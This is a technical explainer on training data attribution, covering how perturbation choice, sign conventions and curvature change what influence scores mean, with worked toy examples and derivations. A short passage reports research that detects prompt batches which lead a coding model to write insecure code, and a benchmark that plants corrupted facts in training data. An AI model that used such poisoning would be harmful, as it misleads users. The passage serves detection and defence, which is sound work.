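# How the choice of perturbation changes what data attribution scores mean

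## What a data attribution score measures and what must be fixed first

Data attribution studies how training examples contributed to what a trained model does. It usually assigns each example a number, called an attribution score. Developers use these scores to find mislabelled examples, decide which data to keep and debug bad outputs, and some hope to use them to pay the people whose work went into a model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) warn in *Under the Influence* that picking out the wrong data can lead to unfair compensation and unwarranted blame.

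A model, such as a chatbot, is a function with many adjustable numbers called parameters, which together form the parameter vector. A training example is one item from the training data, such as a web page or a labeled photograph. The loss measures how badly the model predicts an example. For text, it is usually minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the text, so more probable text has a lower loss. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. Training changes the parameters in many small steps in the direction opposite to the gradient, and the trained model is the parameter vector at which the developer stops. A query is an input, or an input together with an output, for which someone wants to explain the trained model's behavior.

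Suppose a chatbot tells a user that antibiotics cure influenza, which is false because influenza is caused by a virus and antibiotics act on bacteria. An investigator wants to know which training documents led to this answer and is considering four: a forum post by someone who took antibiotics and felt better, a leaflet about antibiotics for pneumonia, a news story about the flu season, and a health agency's page explaining that antibiotics don't work against viruses. The query is the user's question together with the chatbot's wrong answer.

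A score for the forum post compares the real chatbot with a hypothetical one whose training treated the post differently. Resemblance between the post and the answer may be a clue to how the two chatbots differ, but it is not the difference itself. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) ask how a model's behaviour would change if a given sequence were added to the training set, and they score training text for models of up to 52 billion parameters. Scores can also apply to units other than whole documents. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists work that scores single tokens, groups of examples and entire domains.

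### Three choices behind every score

Say that the forum post gets a score of 0.3. The number means nothing yet. It is 0.3 of what, compared with which other chatbot, and how did that other chatbot come about? Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, turn these questions into a definition with three parts: a behaviour measure $B$, a perturbation $\mathcal{P}$ (they call it an intervention) and a counterfactual training process $\mathcal{T}$. The influence of training example $k$ on query $q$ is then

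$$\text{influence of } k \text{ on } q \;=\; \mathbb{E}[B(q, \theta'_k)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}[B(q, \theta)]$$

where $\theta$ is the actual model and $\theta'_k$ is the changed model that $\mathcal{T}$ produces after the perturbation of example $k$. In words, it is the expected behaviour of the changed model minus that of the actual one. "Expected" means an average over whatever is random in training or evaluation.

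The behaviour measure has to be a single number. For the chatbot, it could be the wrong answer's log-probability, its logit (the raw score the model computes before converting scores into probabilities), or its margin (its logit minus that of its strongest rival). The investigator may instead care about something broader, such as a general tendency to recommend antibiotics for viral illness, which has no ready-made number. *Concept Influence* (2026) allows any differentiable function of the parameters as the behaviour measure, such as the summed loss over a test set.

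Some of these choices matter less than they seem to. Li and colleagues prove that if one measure always rises when another does, the two produce the same exact ranking of training examples, so an answer's probability and log-probability give the same order. The proof assumes one changed model per example. It doesn't cover averages over many random runs, because an average of logarithms is not the logarithm of an average. The result also doesn't apply to logits and log-probabilities, because the logit of the wrong answer can go up while its probability goes down, if the logits of rival answers go up by more.

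For the perturbation there are four main candidates.

- **Leave-one-out:** the investigator deletes the forum post, retrains, and compares the new chatbot with the old one.
- **Upweighting:** every document stays, and the post's loss counts for slightly more in the total that training minimises.
- **Mixture perturbation:** the post's share of the training data goes up, and the shares of all other documents go down to make room.
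- **Unlearning perturbation:** the investigator updates the finished chatbot so that it loses the effect of the post, without going back to the start of training.

A perturbation can also change what an example teaches instead of how much it counts. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep an example's instruction and replace its response. The forum post, for example, might be rewritten so that its author recovers with rest and fluids.

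The training process is the easiest part to forget. "Delete the post" specifies a change to the data set but not how that change affects the parameters. We could retrain the model from scratch, optimize from the current parameters until they reach a new optimum nearby, or take a single gradient step, which requires the least compute.

How far the parameters move before they settle depends on the curvature of the loss. The gradient contains the slope of the loss for each parameter, and the Hessian is a table of second derivatives, which measure how quickly those slopes change as the parameters move. The same push from one example shifts the resting point much further where the loss is nearly flat than where it curves sharply. Influence functions, the best-known estimate for upweighting, in effect divide the push by the curvature. The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, which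 means $10^{18}$ entries for a model with a billion parameters, so practical methods only approximate it.

Retraining also introduces randomness. The same data can yield different models, because developers usually start from random parameters and feed in the data in random order, which is why the definition contains an expectation. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, point out that a score of this kind describes what a training procedure does on average, and that no method can attribute the random part of the outcome to data. They fix the starting parameters and the data order, so that the score describes how this particular chatbot would have differed without the post. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, instead explain the whole distribution of outcomes over training runs. They find examples that change the distribution drastically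 without necessarily changing the average. If the average doesn't change, the formula above gives such an example a score of zero.

### Which way is up

Li and colleagues count a score as positive when the perturbation raises $B$, so the sign depends on whether the perturbation adds or removes data influence. For example, a post that makes the wrong answer more likely gets a positive score from upweighting and a negative one from deletion. From here on, a positive score means that the example's presence raises the behaviour measure, so removal and unlearning scores change sign, while upweighting and mixture scores keep the sign that the formula gives them.

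A model small enough to work out by hand shows how much hangs on the three choices. The training data are the numbers 1, 2 and 6. The model has one parameter, its prediction, and training picks the value with the smallest total squared error, which is the average, 3. (This is the plainest case of the linear regression with which Ilyas and Engstrom introduce their notation.) The query is a number whose true value is 3.4, so the squared error is 0.16. The training example 1 then has these scores:

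| Change | New prediction | New squared error | Score for the prediction | Score for the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the 1 and retrain | 4 | 0.36 | −1 | −0.20 |
| Raise the weight of the 1 to 1.1 and retrain | 2.94 | 0.22 | −0.06 | +0.06 |
| Take one gradient step on the 1 (step size 0.01) | 2.96 | 0.19 | −0.04 | +0.03 |

The numbers in the table are exact apart from rounding, yet the 1's score for the error is negative under deletion and positive under upweighting. Deleting the 1 moves the prediction from 3 to 4, which is further from the true value of 3.4, so including the 1 keeps the error down. But giving the 1 slightly more weight moves the prediction further below 3.4, which raises the error. Whether the 1 helps or harms the model on this query therefore depends on which change is meant. If the scores measure the change in the prediction instead of the error, all three are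 negative and the conflict disappears.

The Hessian here is a single number, 6, and the gradient for the data point 1 is 4. The influence-function estimate of the shift under upweighting is therefore 0.1 × 4/6, or about 0.067, while the true shift is 0.065. Li and colleagues call this kind of gap approximation error, and use "specification mismatch" for disagreements like the one over the sign.

A more common source of error is the choice between loss and log-probability as the behaviour measure. Loss is the negative of log-probability, so the two give scores with opposite signs. If the forum post raises the probability of the wrong answer from 0.2 to 0.6, the log-probability rises by 1.1 and the loss falls by 1.1, so the post scores +1.1 with log-probability and −1.1 with loss.

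Published papers don't share a sign convention. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) gives a positive score to examples that raise the loss on a test item, and labels them harmful. In *TICDA* (2026), a positive score means that upweighting the example lowers the query loss. *Traceable Spectral Inference via Influence Functions* (2026) measures the effect on the prediction instead of the loss, and a positive value means that the prediction goes up when the example is removed. Luo and colleagues use the log-likelihood of the target responses, and a positive score means that upweighting the example raises it, which matches the convention adopted here. Even the same formula can change sign between papers. Sindlinger and colleagues note that theirs is the negative of the one in Koh and Liang's 2017 paper, which brought influence functions into deep learning, because Koh and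 Liang reported the effect of upweighting an example rather than leaving it out.

The terms "helpful" and "harmful" also need care, because they usually describe a document's effect on the loss for a correct answer. The investigator's query contains the wrong answer, so a document that is "helpful" in the technical sense lowers the loss on that wrong answer. This is the kind of document the investigator is looking for.

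### Comparing two lists of scores

Scores from different methods seldom share a scale, so researchers often compare the order. Kendall's tau takes every pair of training examples and checks whether both methods put the pair in the same order. It equals the number of pairs on which they agree, minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1 and unrelated ones come out near 0. Sign agreement is the share of examples to which both methods give the same sign. Suppose three methods score the investigator's four documents:

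| Document | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post | +0.9 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Pneumonia leaflet | +0.4 | −0.1 | +0.9 |
| News story | +0.1 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| Agency page | −0.6 | −1.1 | −0.6 |

Four documents make six pairs. A and B order all six pairs the same way, so tau is 1, but they agree on the sign of only two documents, so sign agreement is 0.5. B's scores are A's minus an offset of 0.5, which changes the leaflet and the news story from supporters of the wrong answer into opponents. A and C agree on every sign but swap the top two documents. They order five pairs the same way and one differently, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67, which is fairly high for two methods that give different documents the highest score. If an investigator forgets to flip the sign of a removal score, two methods that agree completely will have a tau of −1 and a sign agreement of zero.

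### One basic definition, or one for each question

Many researchers treat one counterfactual as basic, nearly always the removal of training examples. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat attribution as a prediction that a model trained without the attributed examples will no longer show the behaviour. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) describes the change in test loss without the data as a natural "ground truth", and *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) describes leave-one-out as a direct counterfactual definition. In *Bergson*, which presents a software library for attribution, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) want to find the causal effect of each training item. They say the problem could in principle be solved exactly by the Shapley value, a quantity from game theory that averages the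 difference an example makes over all the smaller data sets it could join. Computing it for $n$ examples takes $2^n$ retrainings, so the library's methods approximate leave-one-out effects instead.

On a small model, at least, anyone can check a score based on removal. But the Shapley value and leave-one-out can disagree even when both are exact, so more computing power would not decide between them. Suppose the training data contains two copies of the forum post, and either copy alone is enough to produce the wrong answer. Deleting one copy changes nothing, so each has a leave-one-out score of zero, while the Shapley value gives each half the credit.

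Ilyas and Engstrom have a broader candidate, which treats the model's behaviour as a function of a list of weights, one for each training example, with zero for an absent example. Removal is then the change in the function when one weight is set to zero, upweighting is its slope as that weight rises, and a mixture change is its slope as one weight rises and the rest fall. The function covers three of the four perturbations but doesn't settle which one to measure. It also doesn't cover an unlearning update to a finished model, because it runs training from the beginning for each list of weights.

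Others hold that the right definition depends on what one wants to know. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) found that influence functions in neural networks match retraining poorly but closely match the result of re-optimising near the current model with a penalty for changing its outputs and parameters. They concluded that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity from the effect of retraining. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) draws the general lesson that one should separate the target quantity from its approximation. Li and colleagues support this with controlled experiments in which changing any part of the definition can reorder the exact scores.

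In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) match the question to what a person has access to. A developer who can rerun the training may ask how much the forum post contributed to the chatbot. For an outsider who has the training data and the finished model but cannot repeat the training, they propose asking how sensitive the model is to the post now. They would measure this by training the model further with and without the post and comparing the results. The two answers can differ because a post may have mattered a great deal early in training even if the finished model is barely sensitive to it.

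The three-number model shows that removal and upweighting are different quantities, so the second camp is right on that point. The first camp can still argue that removal deserves priority, because "would the chatbot have said this without the post?" is close to what people usually mean when they ask what is to blame.

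## Removing an example and retraining

Removal fits the ordinary question about blame, and it is also something a developer can do. A developer who wants to get rid of the wrong answer might delete the documents behind it, and a removal score predicts the effect of doing so. Anyone with the data, the training code and enough computing power can check that prediction by retraining the model without those documents.

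Quirke and colleagues ran such a check on a model with 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, on text related to biosecurity and scored every token (a word or piece of a word) for its effect on the model's answers to biosecurity questions. Then they retrained without the top-scoring 10% of tokens. The loss on the questions rose by 0.062, against 0.003 when they dropped a random 10%. The random deletion is a control, since losing any tenth of the data might raise the loss. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark of attribution methods for language models, corrupted facts in the training data, for instance by changing an Italian cheese's origin to Canada. Retraining without the ten highest-ranked examples for each corrupted entity made the model repeat the false facts less often.

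### One example or a group

Leave-one-out compares a model trained on the whole data set $D$ with a model trained on everything except example $k$:

$$\text{score of } k \;=\; \mathbb{E}[B(q, \theta(D))] \;-\; \mathbb{E}[B(q, \theta(D \setminus \{k\}))]$$

Here $\theta(D)$ is the model that training on $D$ produces, and the averages run over the randomness in training. Group removal puts a set of examples $S$ in the place of the single example:

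$$\text{score of } S \;=\; \mathbb{E}[B(q, \theta(D))] \;-\; \mathbb{E}[B(q, \theta(D \setminus S))]$$

Both formulas give a positive score to data whose presence raises the behaviour measure. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) subtract in the opposite order, so their leave-one-out scores must be negated to match.

A group's score need not equal the sum of its members' scores. A model that predicts the average of its training examples 1, 2 and 6 predicts 3. Deleting the 1 moves the prediction to 4 and deleting the 2 moves it to 3.5, so their scores for the prediction are −1 and −0.5. Deleting both moves it to 6, so the pair's score is −3, twice the sum of the individual scores.

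Models train on data in small batches, so deleting one example can shift every later example into a different batch. The whole run then changes for reasons unrelated to the deleted example's content. *LoRIF* (2026), which presents a compressed form of influence functions, avoids this in its leave-one-out experiments by removing the example from its batch of eight and leaving the other batches unchanged. Quirke and colleagues' software can keep the example in its place and multiply its loss by zero. Developers must also decide whether the remaining examples keep their old weights or divide the deleted example's weight among them, which affects the zero point of the scores.

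### How the linear datamodeling score works

Checking every leave-one-out score by itself would take one retraining per training example, or many more if training is random. Researchers usually test the scores in bulk instead, with the linear datamodeling score (LDS). For one query, it works like this:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, all of the same size.
2. Retrain the model on each subset and measure its behaviour on the query. If training is random, average over several runs.
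3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples in it. The sum is the prediction.
4. Rank the subsets by the measured behaviour and again by the prediction, and compute the correlation between the two rankings.

The last step uses Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical, near 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Researchers then average the correlation over many queries.

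Suppose an attribution method gives the forum post +0.9, the pneumonia leaflet +0.4, the news story +0.1 and the health agency's page −0.6. The investigator retrains the chatbot on four subsets of two documents each and measures the log-probability of the wrong answer:

| Documents kept | Sum of scores | Measured log-probability | Predicted rank | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post, leaflet | 1.3 | −0.7 | 1 | 1 |
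| Leaflet, news story | 0.5 | −1.6 | 2 | 3 |
| Post, agency page | 0.3 | −1.2 | 3 | 2 |
| News story, agency page | −0.5 | −2.3 | 4 | 4 |

Spearman's correlation is $1 - 6\sum d^2 / (n(n^2-1))$ for $n$ subsets with rank differences $d$. Two of the four subsets are each off by one rank, so the LDS is $1 - 12/60 = 0.8$.

A real test needs far more retraining. In *LoRIF*, researchers drew 100 subsets, each with half of the data, and trained five models on each, 500 in total. The subsets are the same size, so adding a constant to every score raises every sum equally and leaves the LDS unchanged. Multiplying every score by ten doesn't change it either. A method can therefore get a perfect LDS even if its scores have the wrong signs or are far too large. But a single score that is far off can lower the LDS a lot, because it enters the sum for every subset that contains the example. *Better Training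 Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) gives this as a reason that methods need sensible scores for all the examples, not only the top few.

### Four methods and 400 retrained models

In a test published in June 2026, Quirke and colleagues compared four attribution methods on GPT-2, a small language model that they fine-tuned on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They scored the training data for 50 test passages, retrained the model 400 times on subsets and computed the LDS:

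| Method | What it draws on | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every update of the training run | 0.983 ± 0.005 |
| SOURCE | A few saved stages of the run | 0.387 ± 0.039 |
| EK-FAC | The final model and an approximate Hessian | 0.257 ± 0.015 |
| TrackStar | The final model and compressed gradients | 0.184 ± 0.015 |

MAGIC, the method of Ilyas and Engstrom, treats the training run as one long calculation that starts with the weights of the examples and ends with the behaviour measure. It works through this calculation backwards. At the last step it computes how the behaviour depends on the final parameters. It then goes back one update and uses the chain rule to work out two things: how much each example in that batch affected the behaviour through that update, and how the behaviour depends on the parameters as they were before it. It repeats this until it reaches the start of training and adds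 up each example's contributions. The total $s_i$ is the exact slope of the behaviour with respect to the weight of example $i$. If $f(w)$ is the behaviour after training with weights $w$, the prediction is

$$f(w) \;\approx\; f(1, \dots, 1) + \sum_i s_i\,(w_i - 1)$$

Removing example $i$ sets $w_i$ to 0, which subtracts $s_i$ from the prediction. The slopes don't depend on which examples one plans to remove, so a single calculation gives predictions for every possible subset, as *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out.

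The other three methods leave out parts of this history. SOURCE, by Bae, Lin and colleagues, splits the run into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each. It needs only a few saved models (six in their experiments) instead of one for every update. EK-FAC is an influence function, so it estimates the effect of removing an example from a small change in that example's weight, and it uses only the final model. TrackStar also uses only the final model, but it compresses each gradient to a much shorter list of numbers before comparing them, which saves storage but loses information.

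MAGIC outperforms the other methods for several reasons. It follows the optimiser's actual path, so it doesn't need the usual influence-function assumption that training reached a resting point. Ilyas and Engstrom also fixed the starting parameters and data order in their test, so any differences between training runs came from the data. The changes to the data were also small. When they dropped a random 1% of the training data, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.96 on an image classifier and 0.97 on Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters. Its accuracy fell as they dropped up to 20%, because a slope measured at the full data set predicts the effect of larger removals less accurately.

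So the result of 0.983 means that slopes can predict the removal of random groups from one fixed run almost perfectly.

Each MAGIC query needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. A single query on the image classifier took 15 minutes on one graphics processor. EK-FAC was 20 to 100 times slower, but its running time hardly grows with more queries, while MAGIC's grows in proportion. MAGIC also requires smooth training, meaning that a slight change in a weight must not make the slope jump about. Many standard training routines aren't smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom's simplest remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but then the data in those steps gets no score. When developers publish only the final version of an open-weight model, outsiders can apply MAGIC to their own fine-tuning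 but not to the original training.

### When one removal disappears in the noise

The standard objection to leave-one-out is that retraining is random. If two runs on identical data differ by more than the effect of deleting one document, comparing one run with the document to one run without it mostly measures that randomness. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* describes the average leave-one-out effect as principled but so noisy that a stable estimate may take an extremely large number of runs.

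Suppose the forum post raises the log-probability of the wrong answer by 0.01 on average, while that log-probability has a standard deviation of 0.1 across otherwise identical training runs. With $R$ runs that include the post and $R$ that leave it out, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is $0.1\sqrt{2/R}$. For one run each, that is 0.14, fourteen times the effect. Reducing the error to the size of the effect takes 200 runs on each side. Reducing it to half the effect takes 800 on each side, so measuring one document with modest confidence requires 1,600 training runs.

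Mlodozeniec and colleagues reply that leave-one-out is noisy but not broken. They argue that a good attribution method should predict how the distribution of outcomes shifts when an example is removed, not the outcome of a single run. They tested this on a small neural network that predicts the strength of concrete. They deleted single examples, retrained with many random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in a run), and compared the results with the predictions of a method that, like MAGIC, differentiates through the training run. For individual runs, the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes was close to 0, because noise hid how good the predictions were. The correlation rose as they averaged over more seeds, and it approached 0.9 with hundreds of seeds.

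Language models give weaker support. *LoRIF* trained GPT-2 on 1,024 passages and deleted 50 of them one at a time, with 50 seeds for each deletion, for a total of 2,550 training runs including those on the full data. Models trained with and without a passage were paired to share the same starting parameters and data order, which removes much of the noise. The average rank correlation between scores and measured effects was 0.365 for LoGRA, an earlier method, and 0.397 for LoRIF. So there is some signal in single removals, but it is hard to tell whether the remaining gap comes from leftover noise or from errors in the scores. Each passage was about a thousandth of the training data. A web page is a far smaller share of a commercial chatbot's training data, so its average effect is probably much smaller.

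Removing an example can change more about the distribution of outcomes than its average. Mlodozeniec and colleagues define an example's distributional influence as the difference between the distributions of outcomes with and without it, and they offer three ways to measure that difference. Mean influence compares the averages and corresponds to ordinary leave-one-out. Variance influence compares the spread. Wasserstein influence measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, so it reflects a change in either the average or the spread. In an artificial task with one input variable, removing the example with the largest Wasserstein influence shifted the average only modestly but made the trained models disagree with one another far more.

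They also checked whether the three measures rank data differently. They removed 20 random groups of training examples, each a tenth of the data, and retrained 50 times without each group. The two most influential groups by mean overlapped with the two most influential by Wasserstein distance by 47% on the concrete data and 54% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The overlap between mean and variance was 8% on the concrete data and 11% on MNIST. Unrelated rankings would overlap by 10% on average, so the groups that most shift the average result are no more likely than others to most change its spread. Twenty groups is a small sample, and these are small networks. Still, an investigator who looks only at averages could miss a document that makes the chatbot's answers on influenza erratic from one training run to the next.

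Ilyas and Engstrom note that a perfect method for single runs could also produce the averages, by repeating the calculation for many seeds, but that nobody can work out from the averages what happened in a particular run, such as the one that produced the investigator's chatbot. However, if training isn't smooth, removing the post could flip the answer under one seed and leave it unchanged under another. The result for the actual chatbot would then be exact but largely due to chance.

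### Two documents that each suffice

More runs don't help with redundancy. Suppose the training data contain the forum post and an advice column that also recommends antibiotics for flu, and either one alone is enough to teach the chatbot the wrong answer. The behaviour measure is 1 if the chatbot gives the wrong answer and 0 if it doesn't. The last column of the table shows a chatbot that needs both documents to learn the wrong answer.

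| Documents in the training data | Either one suffices | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Forum post only | 1 | 0 |
| Advice column only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

If either of two documents is enough to produce the wrong answer, as with the two copies of the forum post, each has a leave-one-out score of 0. Deleting both removes the wrong answer, so the pair scores 1, but the individual scores add up to 0. If both documents are needed, deleting either one removes the wrong answer. Each document then scores 1 and so does the pair, so adding the individual scores counts the effect twice.

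These scores are all correct. A score of 0 accurately predicts the effect of deleting the forum post and nothing else. It is misleading only if someone takes it to mean that the post played no part. Lawyers know the same problem from cases in which either of two fires would have burned down the house on its own.

The Shapley value avoids the zeros by considering every order in which the documents could join the training data. If the post comes first, it produces the wrong answer and gets a credit of 1, and the column adds nothing. If the column comes first, it gets the credit. Averaged over the two orders, each document receives one half. In general, with $n$ documents in the set $N$ and $v(S)$ for the behaviour of a model trained on $S$, the value of document $k$ is

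$$\phi_k \;=\; \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{k\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{k\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The factor in front is the share of orders in which exactly the documents in $S$ come before $k$. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the results of training on everything and training on nothing, which is 1 − 0 here, so ten interchangeable documents would each get a tenth.

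That property is attractive when dividing a fixed sum. But no deletion in this example changes the behaviour by one half. Each document also has a Shapley value of one half when both are needed to produce the behaviour, but in that case deleting either one removes it, whereas here both must be deleted.

Defenders of removal have a simpler answer, which is to remove the documents together. Group removal gives the pair its score of 1, and retraining can confirm it. But it is hard to know which group to remove, since a million documents make about 500 billion pairs and far more groups of three. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) explain in *Rescaled Influence Functions* that researchers like scores that add up because they can find the group with the largest predicted effect by sorting the examples and taking the top ones. This assumes, as Quirke and colleagues openly state, that removing a group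 has roughly the same effect as the sum of its members' leave-one-out effects. The post and the column each score zero, so sorting never finds them. Real cases are often less extreme. A second copy may raise the probability of the wrong answer from 0.95 to 0.97, so each copy keeps a small positive score and may still rank above the unrelated documents.

Rubinstein and Hopkins improve the sums without giving up addition. Ordinary influence functions use the curvature of the full training loss, but when an example goes, its share of the curvature goes too. The remaining loss is flatter, and the parameters move further than the estimate predicts. The rescaled version uses the curvature that is left after removing that one example. In the model that averages 1, 2 and 6, each number supplies a third of the curvature, so the correction divides each estimate by two thirds:

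| | Delete the 1 | Delete the 2 | Delete both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift from ordinary influence functions | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| Shift from rescaled influence functions | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Actual shift in the prediction | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 |

The correction gives the exact effect of removing either example alone, but only half the effect of removing both. It accounts for how each example affects its own estimate, but not for how removing the 1 changes the effect of removing the 2.

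The rescaling helps a good deal on real data. Rubinstein and Hopkins trained logistic regressions, a simple kind of classifier, on five data sets of images, emails and sounds. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples, some at random and some in clusters of similar items, and refitted the model each time. Ordinary influence functions typically underestimated the change, while the rescaled estimates were close to the true values in nearly every case. Their mathematical guarantee assumes that different examples push the parameters in nearly unrelated directions, and its error bound grows with the square of the number of examples removed. Near-copies push in the same direction, so the guarantee is weakest for redundant data. The tests also avoid the randomness of neural networks, because a logistic regression of this kind has a single best solution.

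Sums can also mislead because a group's total may be near zero either when all its members have weak effects or when strong effects of opposite sign cancel, as Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Groups Don't Move as One*. They split each group into two clusters, each made up of examples with similar estimated effects. In one random group of handwritten digits, the two clusters had effects of opposite sign on several classes of digit, which the total had hidden. The researchers then weighted each cluster's contribution using the curvature of the removed examples, instead of simply adding the contributions.

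Choi and colleagues judged the results by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and, unlike a rank correlation, falls if the predicted effects have the wrong size. Fitting one weight for the whole group gave a higher $R^2$ than the plain sum. Separate weights for the two clusters raised it further, from 0.891 to 0.945 for a logistic regression with 30% of its data removed and from 0.965 to 0.975 for an image classifier with 1% removed. Plain sums already ranked the groups well, so the gain is mostly in the size of the predicted effects. However, they measured accuracy against re-optimisation near the current model, not retraining from scratch. The results therefore support weighting influence functions before adding them up, but don't show how well the weighted sums predict the effect of removing data and fully retraining.

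Most of these tests also use random groups, which seldom contain every copy of the same information. A test that drops 1% of the data at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dropping both the post and the column, so probably none of 400 retrained models would lack both. An attribution method can therefore have an LDS near 1 in such a test and still fail completely on redundant documents. Dropping half of the data is a harder test for pairs, because a quarter of the subsets then lack both documents, but with ten copies only about one subset in a thousand lacks them all.

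Removing the top-ranked examples together is closer to what the investigator would do. *LoRIF* did this for ten test passages, each time deleting the highest-scoring examples from a training set of 232,585 and retraining with three seeds. It measured perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts a passage better. Removing the top 128 examples raised perplexity by 0.87, and removing the top 1% raised it by 2.87. Removing the bottom 1% lowered it by 0.68. Both 1% deletions shortened training by the same amount, so shorter training cannot explain why one raised perplexity and the other lowered it. The scores therefore do find groups that matter, but a ranking by single scores would never pick out for removal a group whose members all score near zero.

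## Changing the weight of one example slightly

To measure the effect of removing the forum post, the investigator has to train a second chatbot without it and compare the two. Upweighting the post requires no second chatbot, because the investigator calculates how the existing parameters would change if the loss on the post counted slightly more.

Supporters of this approach want a score that describes the model people use. As Wei and colleagues point out, retraining measures how a training algorithm responds to data, while a calculation at the final parameters describes one particular model. The calculation requires no retraining, so it avoids the randomness that can hide the effect of a single document. The investigator needs the gradients of the query and the training documents, plus an estimate of the curvature, and can compute all of these from the finished model and the data.

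In *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions*, Quinzan, Munir and colleagues (2026) tried to detect whether a batch of requests to a coding model included some that lead it to write insecure code. For each piece of code the model produced, they estimated how far its parameters would shift if that code got a little extra weight in training, and they treated unusually large shifts as a warning. They didn't have the training data, so they computed the curvature from a public collection of code. On models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, the method distinguished contaminated batches from clean ones with an AUROC of up to 0.98 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). An estimate of this kind can therefore be useful to someone who could never retrain the model, though its success at detecting contamination doesn't show that it accurately predicts what retraining would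 do.

### Deriving the influence function

Let $L_i(\theta)$ be the loss on training example $i$ when the parameters are $\theta$. Training on $n$ examples looks for the parameters $\theta_0$ that minimise the average loss:

$$J(\theta) \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\theta)$$

Upweighting adds $\alpha$ times the loss of example $k$, which gives a new minimum for each value of $\alpha$:

$$\theta(\alpha) \;=\; \arg\min_\theta \; \bigl[\, J(\theta) + \alpha\, L_k(\theta) \,\bigr]$$

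At $\alpha = 0$, $\theta(\alpha)$ is the original model, $\theta_0$. The influence function is the rate at which $\theta(\alpha)$ changes with $\alpha$ at $\alpha = 0$.

1. At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction, so $\nabla J(\theta(\alpha)) + \alpha \nabla L_k(\theta(\alpha)) = 0$.
2. This holds for every small $\alpha$, so the left side doesn't change as $\alpha$ changes, and its derivative is zero as well. By the chain and product rules, $\bigl[\nabla^2 J + \alpha \nabla^2 L_k\bigr]\frac{d\theta}{d\alpha} + \nabla L_k = 0$.
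3. Setting $\alpha = 0$ removes the second term in the brackets. What remains there is the Hessian $H$ of the average loss, so $H \frac{d\theta}{d\alpha} = -\nabla L_k(\theta_0)$.
4. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of the Hessian gives $\frac{d\theta}{d\alpha} = -H^{-1}\nabla L_k(\theta_0)$.

One more use of the chain rule turns the movement of the parameters into a change in the behaviour measure $B$:

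$$\text{score of } k \;=\; \frac{dB}{d\alpha} \;=\; -\,\nabla B(q, \theta_0)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L_k(\theta_0)$$

The product is easiest to read from right to left. $\nabla L_k$ points towards higher loss on the forum post, and the minus sign reverses it because training lowers the loss. $H^{-1}$ then divides by the curvature of the average loss, because in directions where that loss curves sharply, even a small move greatly raises the loss on the other documents. The result is a shift in the parameters, and $\nabla B$ gives the effect of that shift on the behaviour.

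Suppose $B$ is the log-probability of the wrong answer about antibiotics. Its gradient is minus the gradient of the answer's loss, so the two minus signs cancel. The post then gets a positive score if parameter changes that make the post more probable also make the wrong answer more probable.

A score near zero may mean that fitting the post better would barely change the chatbot's answer, or that the chatbot has already learned the post so well that the post's gradient is close to zero. If the model gives the next word of the post a probability of 0.999, the gradient on that word's logit has a size of 0.001, compared with 0.5 for a word with a probability of one half. A post can therefore score near zero even if it contributed a lot earlier in training. Wei and colleagues credit a reviewer with pointing out that sensitivity is hard to measure once a model has saturated on an example.

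The formula also shows why influence functions are efficient when there are many documents to score. Grosse and colleagues multiply $\nabla B$ by the inverse Hessian once per query. Each document then needs only its own gradient and a dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the results. Li and colleagues show that other methods have the same form, with $H^{-1}$ replaced by something else, such as a plain step size for a single gradient step.

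For the model that averages 1, 2 and 6, the average squared error has a Hessian of 2, and the gradient of the squared error on the 1 is 4. The prediction therefore moves at a rate of −4/2 = −2 per unit of $\alpha$. If the true value for the query is 3.4, the gradient of the query's squared error is −0.8, and the score for that error is (−0.8) × (−2) = +1.6.

### From a small change in weight to removal

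Each example enters the average loss with a weight of $1/n$. Setting $\alpha = -1/n$ cancels that weight exactly, and the remaining objective has the same minimum as the average over the other $n - 1$ examples. The same slope therefore gives an estimate of the effect of removal:

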